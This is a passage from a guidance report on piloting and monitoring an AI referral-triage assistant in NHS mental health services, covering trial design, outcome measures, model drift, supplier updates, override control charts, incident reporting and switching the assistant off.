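| Stepped rollout | Teams or localities that have started with those still waiting, in a random order | Changes over time, small numbers of teams and updates to the software |
| Randomisation by referral | Letters shown with a recommendation and letters shown without one | Clinicians apply what they learn from one group to the other, and both groups compete for the same appointments |
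| Randomisation by clinician | Clinicians who have the assistant with those who do not | Differences between a small number of clinicians, who also talk to each other |

Only two of the 13 national evaluations were randomised trials, and both randomised whole sites. Most of the others compared results before and after the technology was introduced. NHS England considers this approach better suited to AI because suppliers can update their software during the study. The approach is practical, but it doesn't separate the effect of the software from the effects of other changes. Some evaluators added a similar site without the technology, which helps to account for seasonal differences and changes in clinical practice.

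In elective services, a new rule changes when the waiting-time clock starts for advice requests. If a hospital introduced an assistant when the rule took effect, the rule could raise its recorded waits even though patients saw a specialist no later than before.

In a stepped rollout, some localities are still working without the assistant when a referral rule changes, so evaluators can more easily separate the effect of the rule from that of the assistant. Rolling it out by specialist team works less well at a single point of access, where the same clinicians sort letters for every team. A nurse who sees recommendations only for the psychosis team may start to treat that team's patients differently from other patients. Rolling it out by locality gives a clearer comparison when each locality has its own triage staff.

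Randomising by referral gives the most precise estimate of the assistant's effect on routing. If 15% of patients are transferred between teams and the trust hopes to reduce this to 10%, it would need about 1,400 referrals, half of them with the assistant's recommendations, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Randomising 12 clinicians instead might never provide enough information. If differences between clinicians account for 2% of the variation in transfers, the 12 clinicians can provide no more information than about 600 independent referrals (12 ÷ 0.02), however many letters they read.

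Randomising by referral can give misleading results about waits. If the assistant gets its patients into the queue sooner, they may take appointments that patients in the comparison group would have had, making that group wait longer. The assistant's patients would then have shorter waits than the comparison group even though the service as a whole is no faster. A trust with several localities could therefore randomise referrals in the first locality to measure routing errors, then use a stepped rollout to measure waits.

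The trust should ask the Health Research Authority whether its plan counts as research or as a service evaluation. Some evaluators in the national programme classified their own work as service evaluation, and then could not get data until they showed proof of the authority's approval. They also needed several months to collect baseline figures and let staff get used to the technology before measuring its effect.

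### Outcomes that matter to patients

Time to the right team should run from the day the GP sends the referral to the first assessment by a team that keeps the patient for treatment. The analysis has to include people who are still waiting, because excluding them would remove many of the longest waits. A panel should check a sample of cases, since a team may keep a patient who would have been better off elsewhere.

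The number of transfers before treatment begins is easier to count. A fall is usually good news, but it could mean that teams have stopped passing on patients who need a different team. The trust should therefore consider this number alongside the panel's judgements.

Crisis contacts while waiting include calls to the crisis team, emergency department visits and urgent admissions for mental health problems. The trust should divide the number of contacts by the total time patients spent waiting, because a patient who waits ten weeks has more time to reach a crisis than one who waits two. These contacts are uncommon, so a small pilot will probably not detect a change.

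For returned referrals, the trust should count how many patients a specialist team accepts within six months. Some of these patients will have become more ill in the meantime, but others should never have been returned. The assistant does not recommend returning anyone, but it could affect this figure if clinicians under pressure to work faster start returning referrals they would once have investigated.

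Each outcome should be reported separately for different groups of patients. The national evaluators did not do this consistently, although they had been asked to look at how patients' characteristics influenced the results.

### Why saved minutes may not shorten the wait

Suppose a community team receives 45 new patients a week and can assess 45. Triage takes five days and 360 patients are already queuing for assessment, so a new patient waits another eight weeks after triage and is seen on day 61.

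The assistant then cuts triage from five days to two. Patients join the queue three days earlier, but the team can still see only 45 a week, so the queue grows by about 19 people and the wait in it by three days. The trust could truthfully report that triage was 60% faster, even though a new patient would still be seen on day 61.

Time saved on triage can shorten waits if the trust moves triage clinicians into clinics for those hours. Saving three minutes on each of 12,000 referrals a year would free 600 hours. If an assessment and its notes take two hours, that is enough for 300 more assessments a year across the trust, or about six a week. The gain would be smaller once the trust subtracts the hours clinicians spend on second readings and updating the directory. Better routing could also shorten waits, because a team that receives fewer unsuitable referrals has more appointments for its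 own patients, although the redirected patients still need appointments elsewhere.

At South Tyneside and Sunderland NHS Foundation Trust, software robots help to register more than 136,000 GP referrals a year but do not choose the clinical team. Healthcare Management's *Digital workers help trust beat backlog with speedy appointment booking* reports that the time needed to register a referral has fallen from up to ten minutes to four, saving more than 8,000 hours. In March 2026, 77% of the trust's patients were receiving planned treatment within 18 weeks, compared with 63.5% nationally. But the trust had also introduced faster booking systems and new diagnostic technology, according to HTN's *South Tyneside and Sunderland highlights RPA for GP referrals* (2026). The figures therefore do not show how much the robots contributed to the trust's shorter waits, if anything.

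### Training staff and telling patients and GPs

The mistakes the assistant makes on real local referrals during silent running are good training material. Before the pilot, each clinician should work through a mix of right and wrong recommendations from that stage and explain which they would accept. They should also practise switching the assistant off and triaging without it.

The specialist teams need a shorter briefing, because they will be the first to see misrouted patients. They should know how to report one and whom to phone if the patient is at risk. In Santiago, the developers built a chat into the program so its user could ask them questions. A trust could do the same, with a separate route for urgent safety problems.

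Patients' data enters the system during silent running, so the trust should update its privacy notice before that stage, even though the output will not affect anyone's care. Before the pilot, it should write to local GPs with the start date, which referrals are included, the name of the accountable consultant and a number for reporting problems. It should explain that a clinician still reads every referral and that GPs should phone the crisis team as before. It should also ask GPs not to change how they write referrals. If they begin adding "possible psychosis" to letters to influence the software, the letters used in the earlier tests will no longer match those it receives.

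Patients can receive a short explanation with the message confirming their referral: "Software suggests which team may be best for you. A clinician reads your referral and decides." People with experience of referral for difficult-to-treat depression were positive about the CHRONOSIG tool when researchers asked them about it, particularly if it was used alongside a good clinical consultation. Some patients will still object to software reading their psychiatric history. The trust needs a way to triage without the assistant during outages anyway, so it can offer these patients the same process, and it should make sure they do not wait longer as a result.

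## Monitoring the assistant after launch, and changing or stopping it

An assistant that worked well in every locality at launch can become less accurate even if its software stays the same, because patients change, GPs write their letters differently and teams alter their rules. Researchers call this loss of accuracy drift. The supplier can also suddenly make the assistant worse by replacing the model behind it.

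| What changes | Example | Earliest signal | How soon it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients or record-keeping | GPs adopt a letter template that moves the paragraph on risk to an attachment | More blank pages, late attachments and "not enough information" answers | Within days |
| The service | Two teams merge, or a team moves its age limit | Overrides marked "local rule missing from directory", then more transfers | Days for overrides, a month or more for transfers |
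| The supplier's model | A new version replaces the old one under the same product name | Different answers to a fixed set of test letters | The next morning, if the trust runs the letters every night |

Managers should usually know about changes to the service, such as a merger, before they happen. A gradual change in patients is the hardest to notice. If more letters begin to describe psychosis together with drug use, the letters are still complete and no rule has changed, so the trust may find out only when a panel reviews a sample of referrals months later.

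### Evidence from clinical models in use

In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) followed four AI systems in one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months after launch, during which nobody altered the models. The AUC, which measures how well a model ranks patients by risk, fell by 0.02 to 0.07 in all four. Calibration worsened sooner. In a model that predicted deterioration on hospital wards, the calibration slope, which should be 1, fell from 1.01 before launch to 0.88 in the first six months and 0.71 after that. A slope below 1 means the predicted risks are too extreme. The model's AUC went from 0.82 to 0.81 and then 0.78 over the same periods, so staff who watched only the AUC would have noticed the problem late.

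Missing and late data were more strongly associated with the decline than changes in the patients were. They appeared before the decline or alongside it, and staff could count them immediately, whereas a confirmed diagnosis could take eight weeks to reach the record. Four systems are too few to prove that missing data caused the decline, but a triage service can count blank pages and late attachments with little effort.

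A worse score needs an explanation before anyone repairs the model, as a larger study shows. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) examined a model that scores more than five million American veterans a year for their risk of hospital admission or death. Between 2016 and 2020, its precision among the highest-risk tenth fell from 18.3% to 14.3%, while its recall hardly changed. Admissions and deaths became about a fifth less common over the same period, which is enough to account for nearly all of the fall in precision. The model was still ranking veterans about as well as before.

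Drift is not inevitable. Kolla and colleagues found no significant change between 2016 and 2018, before the pandemic. *Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool* tracked a blood culture prediction model through a year of changing COVID-19 rules and found no sign of decline. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) reports that monitoring at Clalit Health Services in Israel detected a shift in the recorded values of one blood test. The shift had little effect because the risk model gave that test little weight, but the same shift in a more important input could have altered patients' scores.

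These results favour regular checks over retraining on a fixed timetable. Retraining can help. In *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model*, an unchanged model's AUC fell from 0.852 in 2019 to 0.799 in 2024, while a version retrained every week ended at 0.838. But that was a simulation on past data, in which no clinician had seen the predictions. Once clinicians act on a model's advice, new records are less trustworthy as training data.

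### When the supplier replaces the model

A general model can change much more abruptly than patients do. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared successive versions of hosted language models that marked essays. In four of five comparisons, agreement with human markers changed measurably between versions. Claude Sonnet's agreement (kappa) rose by about 0.03 to 0.06 in one update, then fell by 0.09 to 0.13 in the next. A trust therefore cannot assume that a newer version of a good model will suit its task.

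A product name alone in the trust's log would not be enough, because one name can cover several versions that behave differently. Zhang (2026), in *Same Name, Moving Target*, notes that this was true of "GPT-4" in mental health research. *A large language model for clinical outcome adjudication from telephone follow-up interviews* also tested GPT-4, now an older model, by having it judge patients' outcomes from telephone interviews. Its agreement with the reference answers differed significantly between September 2023, January 2024 and April 2025.

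Some failures are obvious. In *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), a small manual test of programming tasks, new model versions added explanations to answers that should have contained only code, or wrapped them in extra data. If a triage model did this, the checking software would reject the answer and staff would notice within minutes. In the same test, one function passed every check one day and failed one the next. The researchers took this as a sign of a silent change by the supplier, but ordinary variation between runs could also explain a single failure.

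A change of recommendation is harder to see, because the new answer looks as tidy as the old one. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, proposes a simple measure of it:

change rate = number of test cases with a different outcome ÷ number of test cases

Suppose a trust runs the old and new versions on 500 past referrals and 30 recommendations change, a rate of 6%. The new version corrects 16 of the old version's errors, makes 12 new errors and replaces two wrong teams with other wrong teams. Accuracy rises by 0.8 percentage points. If five of the 12 new errors send patients with psychosis to the wrong team, the trust should still reject the update. It should also run the old version twice to see how many recommendations change without an update.

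Clinicians have to read all 30 changed cases, because no known signal reliably identifies the ones the update made worse. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) tested possible warning signs on five pairs of openly available models. The new model's confidence partly predicted which answers got worse, but no other signal consistently improved that prediction.

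### How the assistant's errors become its training data

The Oxford researchers trained their classifier on decisions that clinicians had made without it. After launch, the assistant's advice may influence every new decision, which can hide the assistant's errors and then make them permanent.

Suppose the assistant recommends the wrong team for 40 of every 1,000 referrals, and clinicians follow 24 of those recommendations. The receiving teams quickly redirect 12 of the patients. The other 12 stay long enough to count as accepted under the 14-day rule, so the records now list the wrong team as the right answer. An analyst who compares the assistant with the records finds 28 errors and reports an accuracy of 97.2%, although the true figure is 96%. (For simplicity, this leaves out right recommendations that clinicians wrongly override.)

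A year later, clinicians trust the assistant more and follow 36 of the 40 wrong recommendations. If half of those patients again stay where they were sent, the analyst finds only 22 errors. Measured accuracy has risen to 97.8%, even though the assistant has not improved.

The trust then retrains the assistant on that year's records. Many of the 18 wrong labels per 1,000 are for patients whose referral letters mention delusions only in the last paragraph. The new version learns to recommend the community team for these patients, with more confidence than before. Clinicians, who have also seen the improved accuracy figure, override the assistant less often, and the following year's records contain more of the same error.

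Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, call this a positive feedback loop, or self-fulfilling prophecy. In their hypothetical example, a model gives certain patients a 9% chance of survival, so doctors withhold an intensive form of life support. More of these patients die, and the retrained model puts their chance at zero. Conversely, if a model warns of septic shock and doctors prevent it, the warning looks false in the record. Such successful treatment may explain some of the apparent decline in Kopanitsa's deterioration and sepsis models.

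How fast the damage builds up is uncertain. *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022) simulated yearly retraining of a model that predicts death in intensive care. It assumed the worst case, in which every false prediction of death came true. The model got worse, even though the recorded outcomes could make its performance look stable or improved. *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment* (Colacci, Adam and colleagues, 2025) simulated retraining using a review of 100 consecutive alerts from CHARTwatch, a deployed model that warns when ward patients at a Toronto hospital are deteriorating. Contaminated records reduced the AUC by less than two percentage points at each retraining, but the losses accumulated.

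Neither study involved referrals, and a trust cannot measure the effect during silent running. A general model with a directory is at less risk because nobody retrains it on local decisions. The loop can still form if staff paste past decisions into the prompt as examples, or edit the directory to match teams' recent practice.

### Checks that the assistant cannot influence

The best protection is a random sample of referrals that clinicians judge without seeing the recommendation or the decision. If three clinicians each read the same ten referrals a week, at ten minutes per referral, the work takes five clinician-hours a week and covers 520 referrals in a year. If the assistant was wrong for 21 of them, or 4%, its true error rate is probably between 2.7% and 6.1%. One quarter's sample gives a much wider range, from about 2% to 9%, so it would reveal a large decline in accuracy but not a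 small one.

Adam and colleagues also suggest recording clinicians' opinions just before and just after they see a prediction, though they thought this practical only for a random fraction of patients. A triage service whose clinicians already enter a provisional team can do this for every referral, but it still needs the panel because some of those entries will be careless.

Checking outcomes catches errors that nobody could see in the referral letter. Three and six months after triage, the trust can ask the treating clinician which team the patient turned out to need. The question should not mention what the assistant recommended. Patients who dropped out or never got an appointment need a separate review, since no treating clinician can answer for them.

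The trust also needs a fixed reference set, such as 500 referrals from before the launch with the panel's answers. The assistant never influenced these cases, so the trust can use them to compare any two versions fairly. The letters should stay the same, but the panel should date its answers and, when an age limit changes, review the affected ones and keep the old answers on file. As with the original test set, developers must not use these referrals to adjust the prompt. *RADE* recommends a fresh set alongside the permanent one, because the trust cannot use old letters to check how the assistant handles new kinds of referral.

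If the trust retrains a classifier, it can leave out referrals where the clinician switched from another team to the recommended one. Colacci and colleagues found that removing outcomes the model might have affected could reduce the contamination. However, many of the excluded referrals will be difficult cases, which are the most useful for training. In simulations by Adam and colleagues, frequent retraining did more harm when developers discarded older data, so the trust should keep its referrals from before the launch and relabel those that a rule change affects.

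### A control chart for overrides

Panels and outcome checks are slow, so the trust also needs a weekly measure. It can use the override rate, which is available immediately. A control chart plots this rate against limits that show how much it would normally vary by chance.

The worked mental health trust receives about 230 referrals a week, and the assistant recommends a team for about 200 of them. Clinicians usually override 8%, or 16. With p for the usual rate and n for the number of referrals, analysts conventionally set the limits three standard deviations either side:

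limits = p ± 3 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n) = 0.08 ± 3 × √(0.08 × 0.92 ÷ 200) = 0.08 ± 0.058

The limits are therefore about 2% and 14%. A week with four overrides or fewer, or with 28 or more, calls for an investigation.

| True override rate | Expected overrides per week | Chance of crossing a limit in one week |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 8 | 10% |
| 8% (usual) | 16 | 0.3% |
| 11% | 22 | 11% |
| 16% | 32 | 81% |

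If the override rate hasn't changed, the chart gives a false alarm about once in six years. It will probably catch a doubling in the first week, but would take nine weeks on average to catch a rise to 11%. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart is better at finding small, lasting changes because it keeps a running total of overrides above or below the expected number. At a true rate of 11%, the total would be about 24 overrides above the expected number after four weeks, just over three standard deviations for 800 referrals.

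These calculations assume that weeks differ only by chance. In practice, holidays and new staff add variation, so the trust should first plot at least 20 ordinary weeks and widen the limits if the points are more scattered than the formula predicts. It should also recalculate the limits when referral volumes change. With 100 referrals a week, the lower limit drops below zero, so even a week with no overrides would not cross it.

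A rise in the override rate above 14% usually means that the assistant has become worse or that a local rule has changed. A fall below 2% could mean that someone has fixed the directory or that clinicians have stopped checking. If the assistant is still wrong for 4% of referrals, or eight a week, at least four wrong recommendations go through in a week with only four overrides, and automation bias is a likely cause. Reliance on the assistant can also hide drift from other kinds of monitoring. In one of two scenarios simulated in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022), clinicians' excessive trust in a model substantially delayed the detection of its decline.

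When clinicians override the assistant less often, their provisional choices help to explain why. If those choices still differ from the assistant's as often as before, the clinicians are giving way more easily. The trust can then check how long they spend on each letter and how many planted errors they catch.

A recent NHS study shows the limits of monitoring software by how often clinicians agree with it. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, simulated monitoring of chest X-ray software at two trusts, with four readers at each. Over ten sessions in three months, agreement with the software stayed level at one trust and rose at the other, from about 70% to 83% in the fitted statistical model. The readers at the trust where agreement rose were registrars who did the sessions around clinical and on-call duties, whereas those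 at the other trust were mostly experienced radiographers with dedicated time. No reader crossed the control limits. The researchers did not know which X-ray findings were right, so they could not tell whether the registrars had learned when to trust the software or had stopped questioning it.

The researchers also lost some of the monitoring data from one trust because the system kept it for only 30 days and they extracted it too late. A triage service that checks outcomes after six months needs to keep its logs for much longer.

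### Results for each team and patient group

An overall rate can stay steady while one group's care gets worse. If ten patients a week need an interpreter and the override rate for them rises from 8% to 20%, that adds about one override a week across the whole service. *Emerging algorithmic bias* calls this fairness drift. The trust should therefore break down the following indicators by recommended team, and by age, ethnicity, deprivation, language and learning disability.

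| Indicator | What a rise may mean | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Transfers within 30 days of triage | The assistant recommends the wrong team, or a team has tightened its criteria | At least 30 days |
| New referrals within six months for patients whom a team discharged or returned | The team closed the case too early or never met the need | Up to six months |
| Urgent cases found late, meaning patients marked routine who turned out to need action within two days | Clinicians are missing signs of danger, or letters arrive incomplete | Days to months |

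Urgent cases found late are too rare and too serious for a control chart. Clinicians should review each one and look for a pattern across several months. Monitoring small groups also requires longer periods, such as a rolling quarter.

More charts mean more false alarms. If the trust checks 20 charts every week, and each check has a 0.3% chance of a false alarm, it can expect about three false alarms a year. It should decide in advance who will look into an alarm and how quickly.

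The trust should also confirm that its systems can produce each figure. For 2025/26, NHS England's *Advice and Guidance* (2025) required integrated care boards to complete clinical audits in each specialty every quarter, with an extra audit wherever the share of requests diverted from referral exceeded the national average of 45%. HSSIB found that the e-RS dashboard could not identify diverted referrals, so staff would have had to count them by hand. Its investigators saw nobody doing this, although NHS England later gave them one example and said it planned to supply the data.

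### Reporting incidents

When a misrouted patient is harmed, or nearly harmed, the trust should record the event in the Learn from Patient Safety Events service, the national system for such reports. Some providers have local software that sends reports to the service automatically, and others enter them on its website.

HSSIB found that this route is well established in hospitals but weak in general practice, where many misroutings are first noticed. Practices said that local systems did not connect to the national one, that the national system was hard to access, and that reporting had historically been given little priority. Staff also found it hard to recognise incidents. If a patient waits five weeks for the wrong team, for example, the GP may take it for an ordinary NHS delay. The trust can help by letting GPs report problems by telephone or email and entering the reports itself.

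The service has no category for e-RS, advice and guidance or a single point of access, so investigators have to search the free text. Every report about the assistant should therefore include the same agreed phrase, such as "AI triage assistant", and the version number.

If the assistant is a medical device, its manufacturer has separate legal duties. Regulations in force in Great Britain since 16 June 2025 require the manufacturer to follow a written plan for post-market surveillance, which means collecting and assessing evidence about the device in use. The manufacturer must report serious incidents to the MHRA within 15 days of learning of them. The limit is 10 days for a death or an unexpected serious deterioration in health, and 2 days for a serious threat to public health. For a class IIa device, the manufacturer must also write a safety update report at least every two years.

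These duties cover incidents to which a device contributed indirectly, so a supplier should not dismiss an incident just because a clinician approved the recommendation. The supplier cannot see when a patient deteriorates in the wrong queue, so the trust should tell it the same day. The trust should also report the problem to the MHRA through the Yellow Card scheme, because a report in one system may not reach the others. A trust that built its own assistant has no outside manufacturer to investigate patterns of failure, so it should give that job to a named person.

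### Who updates the directory, and what to retest

Monitoring often fails because everyone assumes somebody else is doing it, the problem that gives the interview study *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* its title. The trust should name one owner for the directory, such as the manager of the single point of access, and a deputy. Each team's lead, who already confirms the team's entry every week, proposes any changes. Before a new entry goes live, the owner checks it against those of neighbouring teams, because patients whom one team stops accepting have to go somewhere else. A senior triage clinician then approves the entry.

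*From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment* distinguishes suppliers' updates from local changes because they may need different tests. The same applies to triage.

| Change | What to retest before it goes live |
|---|---|
| A team's address or telephone number | A few letters for that team, to confirm that the recommendation stays the same |
| An age limit or acceptance criterion | Invented letters on each side of the new limit, and past referrals to every team that shares it |
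| A merger or closure | All reference referrals for the affected teams, the block on the old name, and the route for letters already waiting |
| A new letter template or record system | Extraction of facts from 50 new-style letters with attachments, then a few days of silent running |
| A new prompt or model version | The full reference set, recent referrals, reworded letters, urgent cases and each patient group, then two weeks of silent running |
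| A retrained classifier | Everything required for a new model, and a panel's check of a sample of the new labels |

Each change needs a version number, a named approver and a plan for returning to the previous version, as *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends for similar software. The paper treats retraining as an option to consider once staff have found the cause of a problem. Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues (2026) warn that updating a clinical model with new data can introduce new risks. If overrides rose because a team changed its age limit, correcting the directory will solve the problem without the risks of retraining.

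The trust may be unable to return to an earlier version of the model if the supplier has withdrawn it, so the contract should guarantee advance notice of changes and a period when both the old and new versions are available. If the supplier changes the model without notice, the trust should switch off the assistant's recommendations until it has run the tests.

### Switching the assistant off

As during the rollout, any triage clinician can switch the recommendations off. The trust should agree two levels of response in advance. The first is a warning, such as an override rate above 14%, which starts an investigation within a working day. The second is an immediate stop if, for instance, the assistant reads the wrong patient's record, recommends a closed team or shows a pattern of missing urgent cases. Clinicians may need to stop it for only one team or age group, so the software should allow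 that.

*Emerging algorithmic bias* reports that staff temporarily disabled one sepsis model early in the pandemic after its alerts rose by 43%. Breakdowns are more common than deliberate shutdowns. *From compute to care* reports that CHARTwatch was unavailable for 52.5 of its first 14,016 hours in use, including 32.5 hours of unplanned downtime. An equally reliable triage assistant would be down for about 33 hours a year, planned and unplanned.

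On the day the assistant is stopped, letters stay in the normal worklist and clinicians triage them by hand, checking every new letter for urgency first. The trust receives about 46 letters each working day. If the assistant normally saves two minutes per letter, clinicians will need roughly an extra hour and a half in total. The duty manager can free this time by postponing less urgent work. The manager should also tell the specialist teams that referrals may arrive later than usual, and give GPs a number to call if the delay could affect an urgent patient.

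Switching the assistant off does not help patients it has already misrouted. If a faulty update went live on Monday morning and a nurse noticed it at midday on Thursday, clinicians would have handled about 160 letters in that time, and rereading them all would take around 27 hours. They should begin with routine referrals for which a colleague followed the assistant's recommendation, because those patients are the most likely to be waiting unseen in the wrong queue. Clinicians can find these referrals using the log of versions and decisions.

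Before restarting the assistant, the trust should identify the cause, repeat the relevant tests and add the failure to its fixed set of test letters. For the first 100 referrals afterwards, a second clinician should read each letter without seeing the assistant's recommendation. If the same fault returns, or if nobody can explain it, the service should triage by hand.
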